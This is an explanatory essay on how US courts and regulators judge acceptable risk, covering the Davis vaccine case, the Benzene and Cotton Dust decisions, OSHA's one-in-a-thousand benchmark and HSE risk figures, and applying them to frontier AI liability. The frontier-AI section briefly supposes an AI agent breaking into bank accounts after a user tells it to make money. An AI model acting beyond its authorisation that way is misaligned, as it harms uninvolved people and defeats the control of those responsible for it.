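# How courts judge acceptable technological risk, and what that means for frontier AI

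## How questions of acceptable risk reach a judge

Acceptable risk, in law, is the danger that a person, company or government may impose on others without having to stop, take further precautions or pay. Almost every useful technology carries some danger. A vaccine injures a few of the people who take it, and a chemical plant may explode. Legislatures and regulators set most of the limits. Courts get involved later, when somebody disputes a limit or claims that somebody else exceeded it. Even then, judges decide the question the parties bring and seldom name a level of risk that would be acceptable in general. In the United States, a party can challenge a regulator's decision, claim damages after an injury, or ask for an order that prevents an injury. Each route has its own burden of proof, evidence and remedies, and a court may find a risk acceptable on one route but not on another.

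### Challenging a regulator's decision

Federal agencies make rules, grant or refuse licences and punish violations. Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) has let people harmed by such an action ask a federal court to review it. The challenger may be a manufacturer that finds a safety limit too strict or a trade union that finds it too lax. It must have standing, which means that the decision has injured it or will imminently do so, and that a court could remedy the injury. It must also usually wait until the agency's action is final. Courts cannot review some decisions because a statute rules out review or leaves the matter wholly to the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025).

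The judge reviews the record, meaning the material the agency had before it when it decided, without a jury or a trial about the risk. The challenger has to persuade the court that the action was unlawful. The agency must defend the action with the reasons it gave at the time, and neither its lawyers nor the judge may supply better ones afterwards.

How closely the judge looks depends on the standard of review. For most rules and policy choices, the judge asks whether the agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". The Supreme Court set out the modern version of this test in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. An agency fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to its evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view.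 Lawyers often call this hard-look review. For findings that an agency makes after a formal, trial-like hearing, the standard is "substantial evidence", which means as much relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate for the conclusion. The Congressional Research Service describes the practical difference between the two standards as nominal.

Under either standard, a judge must uphold the agency's limit if the agency based it on reasoning from the evidence, even if the judge would have chosen a different one. Courts sometimes defer even more when the agency is making a scientific or technical prediction. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the statute means, including how much authority it gives the agency.

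A challenger who wins under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) gets no money. The court can set the agency's action aside or send it back for a better explanation, and the agency may then reach the same result with better reasons. The court can also postpone a rule's effect during the case, according to *Judicial Review of Agency Action* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. If an agency has unlawfully failed to act, the court can order it to act but cannot dictate the result. For example, if Congress told an agency to issue rules by a certain date, a judge can order the agency to issue them but cannot write them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)*.

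### Claiming damages after harm

A person brings a damages claim after being injured. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, governs these claims. It is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant in a negligence case must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. In a product liability case, the claimant often doesn't need to prove carelessness, only that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury.

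The claimant must prove each of these points by a "preponderance of the evidence", the civil standard of proof. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof—Preponderance of the Evidence*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, defines this as persuading jurors that a claim is "more probably true than not true". The standard concerns how sure jurors are of a fact, not how large a risk was. Jurors who think it 51 percent likely that a manufacturer hid a one-in-a-million danger should find that it did. If they think it only 40 percent likely that the product caused the claimant's illness, the claimant loses, even if the product is very dangerous.

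The federal Constitution does not require states to offer juries in tort cases, but most do, according to *An Introduction to American Tort Law*. The court also hears a much wider range of evidence than in a challenge to a regulator, because each side brings its own witnesses, documents and experts, including material that no regulator ever saw. In federal court, the judge first checks an expert's qualifications and methods, and may exclude testimony that fails the check.

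A successful claimant receives compensation for losses such as medical bills, and often for pain. If the defendant behaved especially badly, the court may add punitive damages. The judgment does not remove the product from the market, and whether the defendant changes the product depends on how much it expects future claims to cost. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, so few of those future claims will produce a verdict.

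### Asking for an order to prevent harm

Someone who expects an injury, or expects one to continue, can ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The judge decides without a jury and has considerable discretion. A claimant who has won the case and wants a permanent injunction must satisfy the test that the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute. The claimant must show that the injury is irreparable, meaning that money and other ordinary legal remedies are inadequate, that the balance of hardship between the two sides justifies the order, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

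Many claimants cannot wait for a trial and ask for a preliminary injunction, which the judge often decides from written statements and a short hearing. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the claimant must be likely to win in the end and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and the balance of hardships and the public interest must favour an order. The lower courts in that case, which concerned naval sonar, had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court called that too lenient. A defendant who disobeys an injunction faces punishment for contempt, so this is the only route by which a judge can directly halt a technology in private hands.

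### A polio vaccine on each route

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of thirty-nine, took a dose of Type III oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The manufacturer, Wyeth, held a federal licence for the vaccine. Researchers around the world had tested it on at least 700,000 people before licensing, and government scientists had tested and released the batch Davis received. Six months before his dose, the Surgeon General had estimated that the vaccine caused less than one case of polio per million doses, mostly among adults, and had recommended limiting mass campaigns with this type to children. The vaccine stayed on the market. Local organisers included adults despite this recommendation, and their posters did not mention the risk.

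If someone had challenged the licence, a court applying the APA would very probably have let it stand, because the record contained large trials, a risk estimate and an obvious public benefit. Davis claimed damages instead. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the vaccine was reasonably safe for the public as a whole, and the jury found for Wyeth. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968) the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment and ordered a new trial. Wyeth had argued that a risk below one in a million was not unreasonable, but the majority rejected this "purely statistical" approach. It accepted that the public interest could justify selling the vaccine despite its danger, but only if the people taking it learned of the danger. The majority held that when a risk is grave enough, in kind as well as in size, to call for a real personal choice, the seller must make sure a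 warning reaches the person choosing. Wyeth had put the warning in a leaflet with each hundred-dose bottle, but Davis never saw the leaflet. One judge dissented because Wyeth had informed the medical society that ran the clinics.

An injunction against the clinics would have been harder to get than either of these. Under today's test, a healthy adult would have had to show that irreparable harm was likely, and the chance was less than one in a million. The public interest in ending polio would also have counted against an injunction.

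So the same estimate of risk could support a licence, defeat an injunction and still leave the manufacturer exposed to damages. This division of labour has critics. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), Wyeth lost again when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Vermont jury's award to a musician who had lost her forearm, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label. Scientific American's *Supreme Court strikes down "preemption" argument for drugmaker Wyeth* reported that the dissent thought it odd that a jury could order what the FDA had chosen not to require.

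### Period, population and the number harmed

The *Davis* opinion also shows how easily a risk figure misleads. Wyeth argued that any sensible man would have taken the vaccine with or without a warning. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The Surgeon General's report predicted only 0.9 cases of natural polio per million people over twenty, so the majority concluded that Davis's risk without the vaccine was about the same as his risk from it. In *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, the economist David Friedman attacks this reasoning.

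The two numbers cover different periods. The 0.9 per million was a forecast for 1962 alone, but people take the vaccine for protection that lasts longer than a year. If that rate had held for thirty years, an unvaccinated adult's chance of polio would have been about 27 in a million, though the rate might well have fallen, since 1962 was already a record low. The numbers also cover different populations, which biases the comparison in the vaccine's favor. "Less than one per million doses" was an average over all ages, and the cases clustered in adults, so a man of thirty-nine faced a higher risk from the vaccine than the average suggests. These differences weaken the majority's view that the choice was close, but do less to weaken the ruling that the choice was for Davis to make.

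A risk figure needs a stated period and population. A one in a thousand chance of death each year adds up to about 44 in a thousand over a 45-year working life, whereas one in a thousand over the whole 45 years is roughly one in 45,000 per year. The population matters because an average across all workers can hide large differences between industries. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported that in 1999/2000 about one worker in 13,000 died on the job in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), compared with one in 389,000 in services.

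These figures all measure individual risk, the chance that one exposed person comes to harm over a given period. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) put the upper limit of broadly acceptable risk at a one in a million chance of death per year. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, it set the limit of tolerable risk at one in 10,000 per year. Societal risk is the chance of an event that harms many people at once, stated together with the number harmed. Under HSE's guideline, an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. HSE based this figure on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warned against applying it directly to very different hazards.

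The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. A chemical plant might have 20,000 neighbours and a one-in-4,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of them at random. Each neighbour's own risk would be one in 1.6 million per year, which is in the range HSE calls broadly acceptable, but the explosion would be more likely than HSE's limit for a disaster of that size allows. A court hearing one neighbour's lawsuit would tend to see that neighbour's own risk, while a court hearing a challenge to the plant's licence could see both measures.

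### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop most of these models. Such a model has no single use whose side effects a trial could count, as a vaccine does. It can write software, give advice or, when a developer connects it to other tools, act as an agent that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The harms that might lead to a court case vary with these uses.

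The most familiar kind of claim is for injury to a user. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offered companion chatbots, and Google after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that the chatbot's human-like design and lack of safeguards had contributed to his death, and a federal judge let the case go forward (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). Such a claim resembles a drug case, with one victim and one product, and individual risk is the natural measure. But a small individual risk can still mean many deaths on a widely used service. If 100 million users each face a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, about 100 will die each year. The service would fall within both of HSE's numerical guidelines, because no user bears much risk and no single event kills many people, though HSE accepted that small risks can add up to an unacceptable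 total.

A model can also help a criminal. In one example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a developer releases a system without reasonably effective safeguards, and someone uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The victims may never have used the system, or even know that AI was involved. In another of their examples, nobody intends any harm, but a model breaks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. A negligence claim over an AI agent's unauthorised act raises the awkward question of whether the developer should have foreseen conduct that neither it nor the user asked for.

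A catastrophe is defined by the size of the harm, and any of these causes could lead to one. New York's RAISE bill, as it stood in June 2025, covered "critical harms" that included mass casualties and damage of a billion dollars. The risk of harm on this scale is called societal risk, and it is the kind that lawsuits for damages handle worst. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms, and that no company can pay out more than it has.

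## Showing that a risk is significant: the 1980 Benzene decision

A regulator may have to show that a danger is large enough to need a safety limit before it defends the level of that limit. In American workplace law, this requirement comes from *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision. The Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not found that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit. The vote was five to four, and the five Justices in the majority could not agree on a single opinion.

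### A policy for carcinogens

American companies produced about 11 billion pounds of benzene in 1976, for use in motor fuel, solvents, pesticides and other products. In 1971 OSHA had adopted an existing consensus limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, averaged over an eight-hour day. Over the next few years researchers established that benzene causes leukaemia, but almost all their evidence came from exposures far above 10 ppm. Turkish shoemakers in one group of studies had breathed air containing 150 to 650 ppm. At two plants in Ohio, federal researchers found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, compared with an expected 1.4. They first reported that exposures at the plants had generally stayed below 15 ppm, but a 1948 state survey had found well over 100 ppm at one of them.

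Only a Dow Chemical study offered evidence of extra leukaemia at benzene levels below 10 ppm. Three of 594 workers had died of leukaemia, when 0.2 deaths were expected, and none of the three seemed to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof. The three men had probably worked with other possible carcinogens, and the researchers found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

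OSHA based its case on a policy rather than on these studies. The policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless somebody proved one, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. When OSHA proposed cutting the benzene limit to 1 ppm, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA issued the final rule in February 1978. It estimated that employers would spend about $266 million on equipment, about $200 million on first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that, and that about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

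### The plurality's reading of "safe"

The dispute was over two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Section 3(8) defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic materials, section 6(b)(5) requires the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, to choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee will suffer material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. The government argued that section 6(b)(5) controlled and required the lowest feasible limit. The industry argued that the two provisions together required a standard's benefits to be roughly in line with its costs.

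Justice John Paul Stevens accepted neither argument in his plurality opinion, the leading opinion on the winning side when no opinion has a majority. In his reading, OSHA may set a permanent standard only to make an unsafe workplace safe, and "safe" does not mean "risk-free". People don't call driving or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. A workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm, so OSHA must first find that such a risk exists and that a change in practices would reduce it.

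Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, whose policy had required industry to prove that a safe level existed. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. This phrase describes how certain OSHA had to be, not how large the risk had to be. OSHA could therefore meet the burden by showing that a one-in-a-thousand danger probably existed, if it also explained why a danger of that size mattered.

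Stevens wrote that a "one in a billion" chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be a significant risk. But if the odds were "one in a thousand" that regularly inhaling gasoline vapour with 2 percent benzene would be fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant. OSHA later adopted one in a thousand as a working threshold, although only three Justices had endorsed this part of the opinion.

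The illustrations also measure different things. The first is the risk per drink, while the second is the risk from regular exposure over a period that Stevens did not state. Somebody who drank five glasses a day for seventy years would take about 128,000 drinks and, at one in a billion each, run a lifetime risk of about 1 in 8,000. Two figures that look a million times apart may therefore differ by a factor of about eight over a lifetime. Stevens probably did not intend such an exact comparison, but the example is a poor guide to where significance begins.

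Stevens qualified the numbers in OSHA's favor. The requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket", and OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or come close to scientific certainty. It could use conservative assumptions, ones that risk overprotecting workers, if reputable scientific opinion supported them. Stevens also agreed with the dissent that deciding whether a risk is significant is largely a matter of policy. OSHA needs substantial evidence for the size of the risk, but the plurality left open how closely a court should review OSHA's judgment that a risk of that size is significant.

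### What the industry's estimate implied

An industry witness had told OSHA that current exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or an annual risk of about 1 in 90,000 for each worker. None of the Justices converted this figure to a risk over a working life. If the same 30,000 people stayed in these jobs for 45 years, 15 of them would die at that rate, or 1 in 2,000. That is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of one that a reasonable person might call significant.

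The figure depends on workers staying for a whole 45-year career. If they each stayed for 15 years, the same 15 deaths would occur among three times as many people, and each person's risk would be about 1 in 6,000. But Congress told OSHA to consider exposure over a working life, which favours the 45-year figure. The estimate also averaged over workers, most of whom breathed less benzene than the limit allowed. In figures from the petrochemical industry, only 7 of 496 exposed employees were exposed to more than 5 ppm. If the 30,000 workers averaged 5 ppm and risk rose in proportion to dose, a worker who spent a career at the full 10 ppm would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

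The estimate was weak in other ways. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out in dissent that the witness himself had called the data "lousy". Researchers had lost track of a quarter of the workers in the Ohio study, and the witness had assumed that all of them were alive and would never develop leukaemia. OSHA might have used these flaws to argue that the true risk was higher than 1 in 2,000. It might also have argued that even 1 in 2,000 was too high.

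OSHA declined to rely on the estimate and added that it had to choose the most protective level "in any event". Stevens saw three possible meanings in this. OSHA might have thought that the rule would save more than two lives every six years, that two lives were enough to justify it, or that the number made no difference. OSHA had made no express finding to support either of the first two, so he would not uphold the rule by assuming it had meant one of them. He added that the Court expressed no opinion on what the evidence could have supported. The decision therefore did not establish that 10 ppm was safe or that a risk of 1 in 2,000 is acceptable.

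### Four views of the same rule

Stevens's best argument was that if any exposure to a carcinogen counted as unsafe, OSHA could impose enormous costs for benefits that nobody could detect. Federal researchers had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively decided that 269 of them were proven. OSHA had not consistently treated every exposure as unsafe. Its rule required no medical examinations for workers exposed to less than 0.5 ppm, although its consultant had said such examinations were feasible. Stevens also noted that Congress can require the maker of a product to prove it safe, as it had for pesticides, but had not done so here.

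Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk, but he thought it had tried to. He would have let it rely on expert opinion when no known method could produce a reasonable numerical estimate. He objected mainly to its treatment of costs, which it had called justified without explaining how it had weighed them. Thousands of substances pose risks that someone could fairly call significant, and an industry that spends all it can afford on one of them has less to spend on the rest, so workers might end up less safe overall. Powell therefore read the Act to forbid spending "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefits.

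Justice William Rehnquist blamed Congress. He argued that the Constitution required elected legislators to decide whether to disregard possible future deaths because preventing them would cost too much. Congress had told the Secretary to protect every worker "to the extent feasible" without settling what that meant, and Rehnquist called the phrase a "legislative mirage". OSHA had refused to set lower limits for some industries partly because different limits would be hard to administer, and he argued that if this counted as infeasible, almost anything could. He would have struck down the provision for any substance without a known and achievable safe level.

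Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, made the stronger argument about the text. Clauses requiring rules to be "reasonably necessary" are routine in regulatory statutes, and courts had never used one to override a more specific command. This clause was already in the bill when senators complained that the bill would require a risk-free workplace, but nobody pointed to it in reply. The senators instead added the word "material" and strengthened the reference to feasibility.

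Marshall also argued that direct evidence about lower levels would not exist for a long time, because leukaemia can appear more than twenty years after exposure and few employers had kept benzene near 10 ppm until recently. If OSHA had to wait for that evidence, workers would bear the consequences of scientific ignorance, and any number it produced in the meantime would present policy assumptions as science. Stevens did not demand precise figures, as Marshall acknowledged, so the objection has less force than it would against a rule that did. Marshall counted at least five Justices who would let OSHA act on risks that nobody could quantify.

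Marshall also warned, in answering an industry argument about the word "material", that a small risk to each employee can still kill many people in a large workforce. The plurality never settled whether significance depends on the risk to each person or the total number of deaths. Stevens's two illustrations give the odds for one person, but he also listed, as one way to judge significance, an earlier OSHA estimate of more than 200 excess deaths a year among 21,000 coke-oven workers. That risk, nearly 1 in 100 per year for each worker, was high enough to be significant by either measure.

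### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

In 1981 the Supreme Court answered Powell's question about costs in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the Cotton Dust decision. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", and at least 35,000 current and former mill workers had its most disabling form. OSHA had set a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air for yarn manufacturing, with looser limits elsewhere, at an estimated cost of $656.5 million. The industry accepted that OSHA could act on a significant risk but argued that the reduction in risk had to justify the cost.

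By five votes to three, with Powell not taking part, the Court disagreed. It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable. OSHA could not strike a different balance for toxic materials. The ruling also affected the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations. The Commission had required a weighing of costs and benefits since 1976, and Rehnquist had used its position as evidence that nobody knew what "feasible" meant. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), the Commission recognised that the Cotton Dust decision ruled out that weighing.

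The same 1981 opinion gave the significant-risk requirement the majority support it had lacked in Benzene. Marshall had called the requirement a fabrication and predicted that the Court would abandon it. He and the other three Benzene dissenters now joined Stevens in stating that all standards for toxic materials must address significant risks.

Together, the two decisions mean that OSHA may not regulate a toxic material unless its risk is significant, and that it must reduce a significant risk as far as industry can manage. Neither rule guarantees that the remaining risk will be small. OSHA expected 12.7 percent of yarn workers to have at least a mild form of byssinosis under its new limit, but it rejected a union proposal for a limit of 100 micrograms because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. The remaining risk was far above one in a thousand, though byssinosis is usually not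 fatal.

### The delegation argument since 1980

Rehnquist's constitutional argument has not won a majority, but it influenced the plurality. Stevens wrote that if OSHA could regulate without finding a significant risk, Congress might have given it so much lawmaking power that the Act would be unconstitutional. He preferred a reading that avoided the problem. A court that doubts whether an open-ended safety statute is constitutional can thus uphold it but narrow what the regulator may do under it.

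Under the lenient modern test, Congress may delegate power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Allstates Refractory Contractors, a general contractor, argued that OSHA's power to write "reasonably necessary or appropriate" safety standards failed even this test. In 2023 a divided panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge. The company's *Allstates Cert Petition Appendix* (2024) reproduces the majority opinion, in which Judge Griffin wrote that courts had "uniformly rejected" constitutional challenges to the Act for half a century.

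The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Justice Neil Gorsuch would have heard it, and Thomas (2024) dissented from the refusal in *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su*. Thomas suggested that the Act might be the broadest delegation to an agency in federal law, and compared it to letting the tax authority impose on a person any tax it considers appropriate. He also counted at least five Justices who had shown interest in reconsidering the test.

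Despite that interest, the Court did not adopt a new rule when it took up delegation the following year. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold the system of charges that pays for telephone and internet subsidies, and it kept the intelligible-principle test. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, two of the Justices Thomas had counted, were in the majority. A challenge to a broadly worded safety statute is therefore still more likely to narrow the regulator's power than to abolish it.

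### Making a finding that survives review

The cotton dust rule is the best model of a sound finding of significant risk, because the Court said it was "difficult to imagine what else the agency could do" to comply with the Benzene decision. OSHA started with the danger under the weaker limit, using data that linked the amount of dust in the air to the share of workers with byssinosis. At the 500 micrograms that the industry proposed for yarn manufacturing, about 25 percent would have some form of the disease, compared with 12.7 percent at OSHA's limit of 200. OSHA explained why it trusted the main study, stated that even mild byssinosis was a significant health effect, and found that the lower limit would significantly reduce it. It considered feasibility only after making these findings, whereas in the benzene rule it had tried to use feasibility in place of a finding about risk.

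The evidence also has to fit the people and exposures that the rule covers. The Ohio study could not support a finding about 10 ppm once it emerged that some workers had breathed more than ten times that concentration. The same problem can arise when regulators apply evidence from one industry to another. According to a later Justice Department court filing, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had some biological activity like that of textile-mill dust. But in 1985 the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence that dust in the cottonseed oil mills posed a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce.

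When the data are poor, the regulator should still give an estimate or a range if a reasonable method exists, and state which assumptions err on the side of safety. If it concludes that no reasonable method exists, it needs evidence for that conclusion, and under Powell's approach it may then rely on expert opinion. It weakens its case if it dismisses every estimate because only zero risk is acceptable.

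The regulator must then state that the risk is significant and give its reasons, because a court will not supply them later. OSHA could have written that the industry's figure meant 1 death per 2,000 workers over a career, that the figure was probably too low, and that a risk of that size justified action. A court might still have questioned the evidence, but it could not have said that OSHA had made no finding of significant risk.

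## How one in a thousand became a working threshold

After the Benzene decision, OSHA began to estimate a substance's death toll among workers before setting a limit. It usually asks how many extra deaths would occur among 1,000 people who breathed the substance at a given level for a 45-year working life, and it treats one death as clearly significant. OSHA took this figure from Justice Stevens's example. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a review of its own methods, it acknowledged that the decision does not require the benchmark. The example became a working threshold because OSHA relied on it in one rule after another and judges began repeating it.

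### What OSHA estimated

An early test of the threshold was ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. In *Occupational Exposure to Ethylene Oxide* (1984), OSHA lowered the exposure limit from 50 ppm to 1 ppm. Landrigan (1984) reported that even at 1 ppm, 1.2 to 2.3 of every 1,000 workers would die of cancer caused by the gas. OSHA called that risk significant, so its new limit still left workers above the threshold. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, reviewed the rule in 1986 and accepted OSHA's assumption that no exposure was entirely free of risk. The challengers had presented one side of a scientific dispute, which the court declined to settle.

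Later rules followed the same pattern for methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers; hexavalent chromium, a form of chromium that welders and electroplaters breathe; and silica dust, which comes from cutting or crushing stone, brick and concrete.

| Substance and year of rule | Change in limit | Estimate per 1,000 workers at the old limit | At the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 | 50 to 1 ppm | 63–109 cancer deaths | 1.2–2.3 |
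| Methylene chloride, 1997 | 500 to 25 ppm | 126 cancers | 3.6 |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 | 52 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 101–351 lung cancers | 10–45 |
| Silica, 2016 | 100 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre (from 250 in construction) | 11–54 lung cancer deaths | 5–23 |
| Silica, 2016 | as above | 85 deaths from silicosis and other non-cancerous lung disease | 44 |

No appeals court ruled on the methylene chloride estimate. In the chromium case, Public Citizen, a consumer group that thought the limit too weak, accepted OSHA's figures and argued about feasibility instead. Industry groups challenged the silica figures one by one and lost.

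### Formaldehyde, where the estimates straddled the line

In all of those rules, even the lowest estimate of the risk at the old limit was far above one in a thousand. Formaldehyde was a harder case. In 1987 OSHA cut the limit from 3 ppm to 1 ppm and concluded that the remaining cancer risk was insignificant. Several unions wanted a limit of 0.5 ppm or lower and challenged the rule in court.

In *International Union, UAW v. Pendergrass* (1989), Judge Stephen Williams of the D.C. Circuit wrote that OSHA appeared to have turned Stevens's example into a "policy norm", at least in the sense that it believed it must regulate when it found a risk of that size. OSHA's lawyer agreed at oral argument. The norm helped the unions, because OSHA would have to set a limit below 1 ppm if a significant risk remained at that level and a lower limit was feasible.

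OSHA relied mainly on an experiment with rats, about 200 at each of four exposure levels. At 14.3 ppm, 103 of them developed carcinomas. Two did at 5.6 ppm, and none did at 2 ppm or among the unexposed rats. But 200 rats are too few to reliably detect a risk of one in a thousand. If that had been the true risk at 2 ppm, the rats exposed at that level would still have developed no tumours about 82 percent of the time. Nearly 200,000 people would be working at between 0.5 and 1 ppm, and a risk of one in a thousand could kill about 200 of them.

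The risk estimate therefore depended on how OSHA extended the rat results down to 1 ppm. Its model's most likely estimates ran from 0.006 to 0.23 deaths per 1,000. The model's cautious estimates, meant to have only a 5 percent chance of being too low, ran from 1.3 to 2.64. A reanalysis of data on 26,561 industrial workers suggested 8.64 deaths per 1,000, about 1,500 times the lowest rat-based estimate. OSHA gave most weight to the low estimates.

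The court accepted in principle that an agency may choose the most probable figure and save its caution for deciding whether a risk of that size is significant. However, the cautious estimates also assumed that at low doses risk falls in proportion to dose, while the others assumed that it falls faster. OSHA had accepted that the proportional curve is right for a chemical that acts together with other carcinogens, and that formaldehyde does so with wood dust, which many of the same workers breathed, yet it gave the resulting estimates little weight. The court called this reasoning "impenetrable" and sent the question back to OSHA, which lowered the limit to 0.75 ppm in 1992.

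Five studies estimated that between 60 and 773 of every 1,000 workers exposed to silica at the old limit would develop silicosis. The range was wide, but every estimate was far above one in a thousand. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit conceded that OSHA's attempt to reconcile the studies was "not airtight", but held that even a figure near the low end would support a finding of significant risk. The court was less comfortable with OSHA's estimate for kidney disease, which rested on a single pooled study, and said it might well have failed if OSHA had relied on it alone. A fixed threshold is harder to apply when plausible estimates fall on both sides of it, because the parties then argue over which model to use.

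### Where OSHA may act, and where it has to stop

Descriptions of the one-in-a-thousand figure have changed over time. Stevens said that a reasonable person "might well" consider such a risk significant. In its chromium rule, OSHA (2006) said the Court had indicated that a reasonable person might consider it acceptable, which is close to the reverse. By 2017 the D.C. Circuit was calling it "the Supreme Court's 0.1 percent benchmark". Stevens's example was about deaths, but the D.C. Circuit applied the benchmark to brick workers, 1.4 percent of whom had small abnormalities on their chest X-rays that were probably silicosis.

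OSHA's 2006 phrasing is misleading because one in a thousand marks a risk large enough to justify a limit, not the point at which a workplace becomes safe. A smaller risk might also be significant. In the formaldehyde rule, OSHA wrote that a risk of about 6 in a million "may be approaching a level that can be viewed as safe", and in 2014 it cited the same passage as suggesting that a risk near 6 in a million could be significant. On either reading, OSHA has left open whether risks between the two figures, which differ by a factor of more than 150, are significant.

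The chromium rule shows most clearly how much risk can remain when feasibility sets the limit. OSHA first proposed a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre, at which it expected 2.1 to 9.1 lung cancers per 1,000 workers. Public Citizen wanted 0.25 micrograms. *Critics of new OSHA hex chromium standard plan to sue again*, a report in the trade magazine ISHN, gives an estimate of 0.53 to 2.3 deaths per 1,000 workers at that level, so even the strictest proposal might not have brought the risk below one in a thousand. OSHA settled on 5 micrograms and wrote that the remaining risk was "still clearly significant".

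The Third Circuit set out OSHA's reasons in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. United States Department of Labor* (2009), which upheld the limit. OSHA could not show that 1 microgram was feasible in operations that employed 56 percent of the exposed workers. Most of the workers in those operations were welders. Some common kinds of stainless steel welding could not meet the lower limit unless the welders wore respirators, which OSHA considers unreliable. Many welders also switch between kinds of work during a shift. For independent electroplating shops, compliance would have cost 2.7 percent of revenue and 65 percent of profits.

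OSHA then applied the 5-microgram limit to every industry, including some that might have met a lower limit, because separate limits would have been hard to define and enforce. Part of the remaining risk therefore reflects administrative convenience rather than technological limits. The silica rule also left a risk that OSHA considered significant, according to the passage quoted in *Silica Exposure by the Numbers* (2016) from AIHA, a professional association of workplace hygienists.

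Few people spend 45 years in one job. But OSHA's chromium risk estimates are roughly proportional to the length of exposure, so five years at the new limit would still carry a risk of about 1 to 5 per 1,000.

### The case for a fixed number

OSHA has tried setting exposure limits without a numerical risk threshold. In 1989 it lowered its limits for 212 chemicals and added limits for 164 more in a single rule. For most of them it did not calculate the risk at each level of exposure. Instead, it looked for studies that found harm at concentrations the old rules allowed, then used its judgment to set a limit, sometimes adding a safety factor. It expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year. Companies and unions challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but in 1992 the Eleventh Circuit struck down all of them. It held that OSHA had failed to quantify the risk from individual substances,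 to justify its safety factors, or to show that each industry could comply.

Alongside the silica ruling, this is a strong practical argument for using an estimate and a familiar benchmark. The benchmark also helps OSHA be consistent, since the agency can compare a new substance with those it has already regulated and explain any difference in treatment.

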